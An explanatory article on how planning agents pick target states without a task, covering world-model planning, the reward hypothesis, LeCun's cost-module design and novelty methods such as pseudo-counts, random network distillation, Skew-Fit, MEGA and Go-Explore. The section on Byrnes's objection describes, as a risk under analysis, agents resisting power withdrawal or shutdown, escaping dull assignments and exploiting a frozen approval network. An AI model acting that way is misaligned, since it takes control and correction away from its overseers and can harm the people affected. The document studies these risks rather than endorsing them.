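# How an agent should choose the states it plans toward when no task is set: novelty, curiosity, empowerment and self-set goals

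## How an agent plans toward a state, and why planning does not choose the state

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program, sometimes with a robot's body, that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. An agent can use this model to test actions before taking any of them, and so plan how to reach a particular state, such as a door being open or a block being in a certain corner. Researchers call this the target state, or goal.

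A person usually picks the state an agent plans toward. When nobody does, the agent needs another way to choose, and researchers have proposed several. It can seek states it has rarely visited (novelty), experience its world model can learn from (curiosity), or states from which its actions can lead to many different outcomes (empowerment). It can also set itself goals slightly beyond its current abilities. These proposals differ on what makes a state worth reaching, and they can send the same agent to different places. Comparing them requires some understanding of what planning does and what it leaves undecided.

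### States, actions, rewards and models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, set it out in the standard way: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward for each step. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, $\pi$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards,

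$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. A state is a full description of the situation. An agent with a camera gets only an observation, from which it has to infer the state.

A task reward is a score that someone outside the agent sets, such as points in a game or the speed of a walking robot. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* that this reward is the only thing that shapes behaviour in reinforcement learning, but that animals explore and play without any such score.

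A world model can be trained without a reward or a task. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained one only on recorded camera frames and the accompanying actions. An encoder compresses each frame into a latent state, here a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and estimates the next latent state. Training reduces a loss whose first term is the squared difference between this estimate and the latent state of the actual next frame. This term alone would fail, because the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every frame the same latent state. Maes and colleagues therefore add a second term that keeps the latent states spread out.

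Some agents learn to reach targets without searching when they act. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state $s$ and the target $g$ as inputs and outputs an action, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, so one network works for many targets. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea from the early 1990s, through a 2011 system that kept a separate value estimate for each goal, to a 2015 network by Tom Schaul and colleagues that covered all goals at once and generalised to new ones. Such agents can also learn from failure, because an agent that aimed for one state and ended in another has an example of how to reach the second.

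*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, formally defines a goal by a vector that identifies it to the policy, a function that scores each state for that goal, and a function that sets the timescale for achieving it. Many systems simply use states as goals.

### Planning toward an image

A planner with a world model works in a loop. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, ran it in small simulated worlds, in one of which a ball has to get from one room to another through a doorway. Their steps are typical of current systems:

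1. Pass the current camera image and an image of the target through the encoder. This gives two latent states, $z_t$ and $z_g$.
2. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
3. Run each sequence through the world model, feeding every predicted latent state back in as the start of the next prediction, up to the predicted end state $\hat z_H$.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$ between its predicted end and the target. Lower is better.
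5. Keep the best sequences, draw a new batch that resembles them, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times. This search goes by the name of the cross-entropy method.
6. Carry out the first action of the winning sequence, take a new camera image and start again.

Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences in each round and keep the best 30. They run 30 rounds in a block-pushing task and 10 in their other environments. Each sequence is five predictions long, and each prediction covers five small movements, so a plan covers 25 movements. In the block-pushing task, a plan requires up to 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions. Their agent then carries out the whole plan before it observes its surroundings again, which saves computation but gives errors more time to grow.

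The method also works outside simulation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the same kind of search on robot arms in two laboratories. With 800 candidates in each round, the planner took 16 seconds to choose each action, and the arms moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials.

The states in these systems are large. Keller and colleagues use colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, each of which contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos start from images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and pass them through a pretrained image encoder called I-JEPA. It divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 1,280 numbers. The resulting latent state has 327,680 numbers, more than twice as many as the image. Step 4 reduces all of these numbers to one distance, weighting them equally, which can make a spot just across a wall from the target look nearly as good as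 the target.

### What the search leaves open

Written as a formula, the planner solves

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H(a_{1:H}) - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

The planner searches over the actions $a_{1:H}$, and the target $z_g$ must be set before the search starts. Searching over targets as well would not help, because the agent could get a perfect score, a distance of zero, by staying still and choosing its present state as the target.

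Such planners rank candidates only by their distance to the target's latent state, as Hara and Suzuki (2026) stress in *Supervise What Decides Success*. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) likewise treats the planning target as part of a cost separate from the world model. This separation makes planning flexible. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drew random goal states in six kinds of environment, including mazes and a rope on a table. Within each environment, it used the same model and search for every goal, with no reward model. The procedure accepts any target equally well, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing among them.

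In published experiments, the targets therefore come from the experimenters. Hara and Suzuki take a state from a recorded demonstration and use the state reached 25 steps later as the target, which guarantees that the agent can reach it. For the cup, the V-JEPA 2 experimenters supplied three images for the planner to work toward in turn: the cup in the gripper (4 steps), near its destination (10 steps), and in place (4 steps). *EpicWorldModel* (2026) lists the dependence on goal images as a limitation, because such an image may not be available once the robot is in use.

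Picking targets at random from everything an agent could represent would fail badly. If each of the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image can take 256 values, there are about $10^{29{,}592}$ possible images. A camera that took ten pictures a second for 80 years would record only about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$. Nearly all possible images look like television static and match no scene. Latent states carry a similar risk, since nothing guarantees that an arbitrary list of 192 numbers is the encoding of any observation. If the target is impossible, the search still returns the action sequence whose predicted end is closest to it, and the agent starts to follow that sequence without any warning that the target is impossible.

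Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unreachable target, using a small game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. A model that generates targets may produce an image that matches no state of the game, such as one without the agent in it. It may also produce a real state that the agent can no longer reach. The agent cannot drop the sword, so once it has picked the sword up, it can never return to a state without it. Zhao and colleagues observe that many planners rely on the unstated assumption that the agent can reach any target a model can generate. They add a network that estimates how many steps a target would take and rejects those it judges unreachable. This filter does not choose among the targets that remain.

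Even a sensible target can be too far away for the search to reach. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners that looked five steps ahead on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. To rule out bad predictions as the cause of failure, they replaced the learned model with the simulator. The arm then succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. When no candidate action sequence reaches the target, good and bad sequences can end at similar distances from it, and a necessary detour counts against the sequence that takes it.

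Closer subgoals fix much of this. For distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues' learned model succeeded in 30% of episodes when it replanned from new observations, and in 76% when they gave it closer subgoals from an expert's run. It succeeded in 47% when it imagined all the way to the goal. So even after someone has set the final goal, what to aim for next has to be decided every few steps.

### A reward on every state, or a chosen target

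A designer can direct an agent by assigning a reward to every state or by giving it an explicit target. Keller and colleagues use rewards in their experiments, and the agent has no target image to match during exploration. The world model predicts 15-step trajectories, a formula assigns a reward to each predicted state, and training shifts the policy toward actions that lead to more predicted reward. The planner of Mylonas and Spyropoulos instead receives one target and evaluates every other state only by its distance from that target.

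A goal and a reward function can each be converted into the other, up to a point. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives every goal $g$ its own reward function, $r_g$. The simplest such function equals 1 when the agent is at the target and 0 everywhere else. Conversely, an agent with a reward for every state can look for the state with the highest reward and plan toward it.

This second translation leaves out the rewards an agent collects along the way. An agent may do better on a long route through several fairly good states than on a short route to the best one. Zhao and colleagues account for this by measuring a target's usefulness as the discounted reward the agent gathers en route plus the discounted value of the state where it ends up. An explicit target can also stay fixed for a whole episode, whereas rewards that depend on the agent's own history change as it acts. For example,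 a state stops being rare after enough visits.

An agent's direction can be a reward or a target, and either can come from outside or from the agent itself. A game score is a reward and a goal image is a target, both supplied from outside. The agent can also compute its own reward, such as a novelty bonus, or choose its own target, such as the next skill to practise. In each case, something other than the planner ranks the states.

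### The word "intrinsic"

Researchers call a reward intrinsic when the agent computes it from its own experience, model or abilities, without reference to a task. The term comes from psychology. In the 1950s some psychologists explained exploration by adding drives to explore and to handle things to existing drives such as hunger and thirst. Robert White criticised that approach in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959) and, in Keller and colleagues' summary, presented exploration and play as intrinsically motivated routes to competence. Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1960 that people look for a balance between the new and the familiar, and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later tied intrinsic motivation to competence and self-determination. Psychologists use the term for doing something for the satisfaction of doing it. Computer scientists left satisfaction out of their definition, and in their work a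 programmer writes the formula for the reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden facts about the environment.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many of those formulas use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

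$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of $-(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.5\log_2 0.5) = 1$ bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result. Ten equally likely outcomes give 3.32 bits. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over many states has a high entropy of visited states, and one that stays in a corner has a low one.

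Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows $Z$:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Belikov uses an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. If it picks each move with probability one quarter, its next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information between move and next cell is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that every move lands the agent in one of the four neighbouring cells at random, the next cell still has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the move now removes none of it, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0. The outcomes are equally varied in both cases, but the agent influences them only when the floor isn't slippery, and empowerment builds on this difference.

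### A building with five rooms

An invented example lets us compare the views numerically. An agent has been wandering through a building with five rooms, training its world model as it goes. For each room, it has one target state it can try to reach.

| Room | Visits | Prediction error, earlier → now | Distinct outcomes the agent can reliably produce | Success at reaching the target, earlier → now |
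|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 100 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 4 | 100% → 100% |
| Closet | 4 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 2 | 90% → 90% |
| Room with a screen of random static | 25 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 2 | 95% → 95% |
| Workshop | 16 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 8 | 10% → 40% |
| Control desk | 64 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 16 | 100% → 100% |

Prediction error is the world model's average error in predicting what the agent will observe next in that room, where 0 means perfect prediction. The distinct outcomes are the results the agent can bring about at will from inside the room. At the control desk, these are 16 settings of the building's lights and doors. Success is the share of attempts in which the agent brings about the room's target state. In the room with the screen, the target leaves out the pattern on the screen because no action could reproduce it.

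The views use different columns of the table. An agent that seeks rare states needs only the visits. A curious agent needs the prediction errors, and some versions of curiosity require both the earlier error and the present one. An agent that seeks empowerment needs the number of outcomes, and one that practises goals just within its reach needs the success rates. A person who wants something from the closet can send the agent there without consulting the table.

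## The view that a person or a task should set the target

Suppose the person in the building asks the agent to go to the hallway because a visitor is waiting there. The agent already knows the hallway well and always reaches its target there, so by the measures in the table it has no reason to go again. It goes anyway, and the trip is worth making because of the visitor, which none of those measures take into account.

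In most reinforcement learning, a person sets the target. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, assumes that a user defines the reward to get some desired behaviour. One advantage is that someone wants the result. A target fixed in advance also makes success measurable. The robot arms that moved a cup in 80% of trials have a meaningful score only because the experimenters had decided where the cup should go. An agent that picks its own targets could raise its score by picking easier ones. And if the agent breaks something while pursuing a set target, the person who chose that target has to answer for the damage. An agent that follows a novelty formula has a programmer too, but the programmer may not have known which room the formula would lead to.

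### Which goals a reward can express

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that people can describe whatever they mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. Researchers now call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, a person can always write down what they want as a reward.

Whether this claim is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a version that is trivially true. If the goal is a particular way of behaving, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent's action matches that behaviour and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can do this already knows the right action in every state. If the goal is instead a set of preferences among outcomes, a sum of rewards can represent it only if the preferences satisfy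 the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and a further axiom of additivity. Without additivity, the agent may need a second signal that multiplies rewards.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise specifies the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without accepting or rejecting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that such conditions exclude goals that leave some outcomes unranked and goals that involve values with no common scale. A hospital that refuses to set any exchange rate between privacy and speed may have such a goal. The goal "be in the hallway" is not excluded, because the simple reward for being at a target covers it.

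### Exploration in the service of reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make the bolder claim that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough world can produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence, including knowledge, perception and language. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. The choice of reward may hardly matter, because even an agent that earned +1 for each round pebble might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble-collecting company.

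On this view an agent needs no separate drive toward the new or the learnable, because it will explore whenever it expects exploring to increase its reward. Suppose looking into an unfamiliar room reduces reward by 1 and has a 20% chance of revealing a shortcut that adds 10. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so a reward-maximising agent looks. With a 5% chance the expected gain is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent doesn't look. The weakness of this view is that an agent that has never looked into such rooms has no good estimate of the chance, and may need some other reason to explore before it can work out when exploring increases reward.

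The main evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, where Silver and colleagues worked. Its reward in Go was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone it learned openings, tactics and when to play safe, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The same method then worked for chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues concede that these settings are far narrower than the natural world, that they can't guarantee how fast an agent would learn, and that one could build environments in which it would fail. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and complained that it rests on repeated assertion. AlphaZero is better evidence than the animal examples, though only about games. The complaint is fair about the animal examples, since one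 can describe nearly any ability after the fact as serving some reward.

### Where the reward comes from

No programmer gives a squirrel its reward for eating. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two measures that are easy to run together. Fitness, $F$, scores a whole lifetime from outside, as reproductive success does for an animal. The reward, $r$, is the signal from which the agent learns while it lives. The best reward for an agent $A$ is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average across the environments $E$ it might be born into:

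$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where $R_A$ is the set of possible rewards and $h$ is the history of the agent's life in $E$ as it learns from $r$. Evolution does this search for animals, and a designer can do it for machines.

In one experiment the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escaped. Each meal added 1 to its fitness. In one condition the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 on most steps, but −0.01 on a step when a box was half open. Opening a box therefore raised the agent's reward by 0.04, whether or not there was food inside.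 Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and when food appeared they were ready to eat at close to their full rate. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to learn to use the boxes after the food appeared.

The agent's first 10,000 steps would look like play to an observer, but the reward for that behavior came from a search whose only criterion was how much food the agent ate. On this account, intrinsic reward is derived from a task, though the agent never sees the derivation.

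Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), support the account with findings from animals. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Evolution probably built in this motive, rather than animals learning to like exploring because it led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link, and exploring keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards fade. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they connect to fitness, with no sharp line between them. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) shows that there is still dispute over what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people.

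The account is of limited help to someone building an agent, because the search needs a fitness measure and a range of environments, and it has to run many lifetimes for each candidate reward. In the experiment, food always came in boxes, so a liking for boxes was bound to increase fitness. A designer who can't list the tasks an agent will face has no fitness function to search with.

### A fixed cost and a changeable task

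Yann LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design in which the builder fixes an agent's basic drives once and the current task determines how it applies them. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. The agent plans in the usual loop, with separate modules for perception, the world model and the choice of actions, but a cost module scores the predicted states in place of the distance to a target image. A short-term memory keeps the states and their costs. The cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum, and lower is better:

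$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s).$$

The $IC_i$ are the terms of the intrinsic cost. They might measure a low battery, too much force on an arm or the pain of people nearby. The builder writes them, and they stay fixed during learning. The $TC_j$ belong to a trainable critic, which retrieves past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them from memory, and learns to predict those costs. The agent then doesn't have to simulate everything that might follow a state. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task.

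Curiosity would be one of the fixed terms. LeCun includes it to draw the agent to places where the world model's predictions are wrong or uncertain, so that the model learns from more varied situations. The configurator could give this term a large weight while the agent is idle and a small one once somebody asks for the hallway. But LeCun is wary of reweighting the fixed terms much, because some are there for safety, and would rather have the configurator adjust the critic.

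LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) draws a sharper division between a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and unchangeable guardrail objectives, which apply to every predicted state on the way. If the goal is to get from an office in New York to Paris, the top level of the plan makes reaching the airport a subgoal, and a lower level breaks that into going down to the street and finding a taxi.

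This leaves the choice of the next target to the configurator, which LeCun calls the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. The 2022 paper does not specify how the configurator would break a task into subgoals, such as getting to the airport when a person has set Paris as the destination. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the open problems.

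LeCun also rejects the argument of *Reward is enough* because he thinks a single number per step carries little information. In his proposed design, agents learn mostly by predicting observations and only a little from reward. In the lecture, he advises researchers to plan with a world model and use reinforcement learning only when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction. One can therefore want people to set the targets without thinking that agents should learn mainly from reward.

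### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that LeCun's paper describes the fixed intrinsic cost in a few phrases, although everything the agent wants depends on it. Some of the drives LeCun mentions could lead a capable agent to act against its owners. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to stop people from withholding power, and a curious one has a reason to escape a dull assignment.

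Byrnes thinks the terms meant to make the agent kind are no safer. Byrnes imagines building them by having people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A network learns to predict the combined rating, and the builders freeze it inside the cost module. The robot could then earn a nearly perfect rating from a scene of heavily drugged people who keep thanking it for more drugs. The network will make mistakes on scenes unlike those the raters saw, and the critic will make mistakes about plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes both problems worse because a planner searches for the best score, so it tends to find plans whose scores are mistakenly high.

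Byrnes considers several replies. The builders could leave out hunger, pain and curiosity, but the agent may not learn enough without curiosity, and even a wish to design better solar cells would give it reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. They could treat the agent well, but people respond to kindness partly because they have other motives, and nobody knows how to write those motives as code. A defender could also say that LeCun's paper is a position paper and leaves every module vague. Byrnes answers that anyone planning to create a new intelligent species would have to settle its motives before the other details.

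LeCun's cost module takes the perception module's estimate of the state as input, whereas the one in Byrnes's sketch takes raw video. LeCun's choice might rule out some simple tricks with pixels, but a frozen cost network could misread the estimates if perception kept learning and changed how it encoded the world. Roman Leventov's response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes's points. LeCun's later guardrails have the right role, but the lecture gives no formula for them either. For very capable agents, Byrnes has the stronger argument. The objection has much less force for a robot arm that has to match an image of a cup. Byrnes agrees that people should set the target, but doubts that anyone yet knows what to write.

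### Difficulties for outside targets

An agent that is rewarded only for success gets no guidance until it first succeeds, because every failure before then earns zero and the agent cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless try. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. When the workshop's success rate was 10%, that meant ten attempts. If a task needs 20 correct moves in a row and the agent picks each at random from four options, the average is $4^{20}$ attempts, or about a trillion.

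AlphaZero learned from a reward that came only at the end of each game, but its games did end, and both wins and losses gave it information. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can also learn from its own predictions of observations and future reward. Predicting reward is little help before any reward has arrived, and predicting observations helps but doesn't determine where the agent should go. A more practical answer is for the designer to add intermediate guidance, such as closer subgoals or an inner reward like the one for opening boxes.

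A written reward can also miss what its author wanted, even in a very simple world. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the agent gained fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalized it 0.04 more per step for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone. Reward functions with no penalty for thirst did worse, as did those that rewarded not being thirsty too strongly, because they produced agents that drank regularly but ate too seldom. The experimenters could find the right penalty because they knew the fitness function exactly, whereas someone who wants a clean kitchen rarely has such an exact measure of what they want.

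For vague goals, Silver and colleagues suggest that people reward the agent as it goes, for instance with a thumbs-up. This catches mistakes that a person can see, but an agent that maximises approval may get it in ways the person would reject on a closer look. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their reliance on a single number and defends methods that handle several objectives, which Silver and colleagues regard as suited to special cases. A defender of outside targets can fairly add that a programmer also has to write the formula that scores novelty or curiosity, and can get it wrong in the same way.

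An agent that pursues only the targets people set can be unprepared for the next task. If people only ever send it to the hallway, its prediction error stays at 0.1 there and at 0.5 in the workshop, and someone will eventually give it a task in the workshop. Silver and colleagues make a similar point against learning only from recorded data, since records of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They rely instead on a world so rich that even one reward demands wide experience, but a robot with a single errand doesn't live in such a world. LeCun proposes training one world model for many tasks and using curiosity to broaden the experience it learns from. Someone who believes people should set the targets can accept this and treat curiosity as preparation for whatever people ask next. Experiments can then test how well curiosity prepares an agent.

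## The view that the agent should seek what it has rarely seen

The agent in the building has visited the hallway 100 times and the closet 4 times, which prepares it poorly if the next request could concern any room. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent that doesn't know its future tasks should visit as many states as possible and learn to reach each of them on request.

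Entropy measures how evenly visits are spread. The agent's 209 visits have an entropy of 1.79 bits, but would have 2.32 bits if they were spread equally over the five rooms. Bringing every room up to the hallway's 100 would take 291 more visits. The entropy has to cover the agent's whole experience, because an agent can have many possible next states at every step and still stay in one small area, as Belikov points out.

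Visiting every room equally often isn't enough, since an agent that has only learned to keep moving can't go to a particular room when someone asks. Pong and colleagues therefore maximise the mutual information between the agent's goal and the state where it ends up, which is the entropy of the final state minus the entropy that remains once the goal is known. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over the five rooms scores 2.32 − 0 = 2.32 bits if it always ends in the room it was aiming for, and 2.32 − 2.32 = 0 bits if it ignores its goals.

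### Counting visits

The simplest way to even out visits is to pay the agent a bonus that shrinks as a state becomes familiar. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a method from 2008 in which Strehl and Littman added such a bonus to the reward:

$$r^{+}=r+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $N$ is the number of visits and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. If there is no task, $r$ is zero. Strehl and Littman counted each action in each state separately, but counting visits to rooms is enough for this example. With $\beta=1$, the bonuses are 0.1 for the hallway, 0.5 for the closet, 0.2 for the room with the screen, 0.25 for the workshop and 0.125 for the control desk. The agent goes to the closet. After 12 more visits, the closet's bonus has fallen to 0.25, equal to the workshop's, and the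 agent starts to divide its time between the two.

The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ because the likely error in an average of $N$ observations shrinks at that rate. The bonus is therefore large where the agent's estimates could still be badly wrong. Strehl and Littman used this to prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can explore too little for such a guarantee to hold.

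### When no image recurs

An agent with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every image has a count of zero and looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a model that estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model were counting, these would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the total count. Solving the two equations gives

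$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For the closet, $\rho = 4/209$ and $\rho' = 5/210$, and the formula returns exactly 4. The formula also works for images the agent has never seen. Suppose the model gives a new view of the hallway a probability of 0.0100 before training on it and 0.0101 after. The model has barely changed, and the pseudo-count is 99. If the probability of an image of an unknown room rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is 0.1.

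Bellemare and colleagues tested this on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which the player moves a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for a completed crossing was almost zero the first time and then grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the fraction differed between states, so they are better for ranking states than for counting visits. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) applied the same formula to PixelCNN, a neural network that models images. The theory requires the density model to learn more slowly as experience accumulates, which is awkward for a neural network.

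Distances between latent states offer another estimate. If the fifth-nearest earlier state is far away, the agent has rarely been in that region. In a latent space of $d$ dimensions, the density around state $i$ is roughly proportional to $1/r_i^{\,d}$, where $r_i$ is the distance to that neighbour. Averaging the negative logarithm of the density over all $n$ visited states gives an estimate of their entropy:

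$$\hat H\approx\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i}\log_2 r_i+\text{constant}.$$

In two dimensions, a state whose fifth-nearest neighbour is twice as far away lies in a region a quarter as dense, and adds 2 more bits to the sum before averaging. An agent rewarded with $\log r_i$ therefore tends to spread out the states it visits. The result depends on how the encoder arranges the latent states, since stretching one dimension changes which states look far apart.

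### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to estimate novelty without a density model or a store of past states. It has four steps:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This target network turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ with no particular meaning.
2. Create a second network, the predictor, whose output $\hat f(x)$ should match the first network's.
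3. Train the predictor on the observations the agent meets.
4. Pay the agent the squared error, $\lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2$, as its intrinsic reward.

The predictor becomes accurate on familiar kinds of observation and remains inaccurate on others. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, which is meant to keep the agent from being drawn to random noise, as it can be when other prediction errors are used.

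One risk is that the predictor learns to copy the target network even on observations the agent has never had. The digit test suggests that ordinary training doesn't do this quickly, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the signal disappears over time as the predictor generalises, and that the method needs a well-chosen random network to start with. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

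Because the reward is a prediction error, some papers, such as *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), present it as a curiosity reward. But the predictor learns nothing about what follows from the agent's actions, and its error serves only as a substitute for a visit count, so the method belongs with novelty. Novelty and curiosity are closely related in any case. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a suitable density model, the information gained from seeing a state is at most $1/\hat N$. Seeing a state with a pseudo-count of 100 therefore adds little to a model of which states occur, though it might still improve a world model's predictions of what happens next.

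### Rare states as explicit targets

Instead of receiving a bonus for reaching rare states, an agent with a goal-conditioned policy can choose a rare state and aim for it. In Skew-Fit, a method by Pong and colleagues, the agent pursues some goals and records the states it reaches. It weights each recorded state by $q^{\alpha}$, where $q$ is the state's estimated density and $\alpha$ is between −1 and 0, so that rare states get more weight. It then trains a model to generate states in these new proportions and draws its next goals from that model. Under certain conditions, the goals converge to an even spread over all valid states, even though the agent has no list of those states at the start. A real robot trained this way learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a task reward.

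*Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) argues that spreading goals evenly is too cautious, because most goals then lie well within the region the agent already knows. Its method, MEGA, draws 100 candidates from the goals the agent has already achieved, discards those it now seems unlikely to achieve, and picks the one where past achieved goals are least dense. After reaching that goal, the agent acts more randomly to find new states. In the paper's mazes and block-stacking tasks, MEGA explored much faster than drawing goals evenly did. A variant for agents with a known task gradually switches to the task's own goals as the achieved goals come to cover them.

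Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), separates returning to a known state from exploring. The agent keeps an archive of cells, which are groups of similar states, and the best known route to each. It selects a cell with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of times it has seen the cell while exploring. It returns there without exploring on the way, takes random actions for a while, and adds any new cells to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting a house one room at a time, always moving to adjacent rooms.

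These rules send the agent in the building to different rooms, if every visit counts and MEGA discards no candidates:

| Room | Share of past visits | Skew-Fit, α = −0.5 | Skew-Fit, α = −1 | Go-Explore | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 48% | 34% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Closet | 2% | 7% | 20% | 40% | 86% |
| Room with a screen | 12% | 17% | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Workshop | 8% | 14% | 20% | 22% | 14% |
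| Control desk | 31% | 28% | 20% | 11% | 0% |

MEGA chooses the workshop only when none of its 100 candidates happens to come from the closet.

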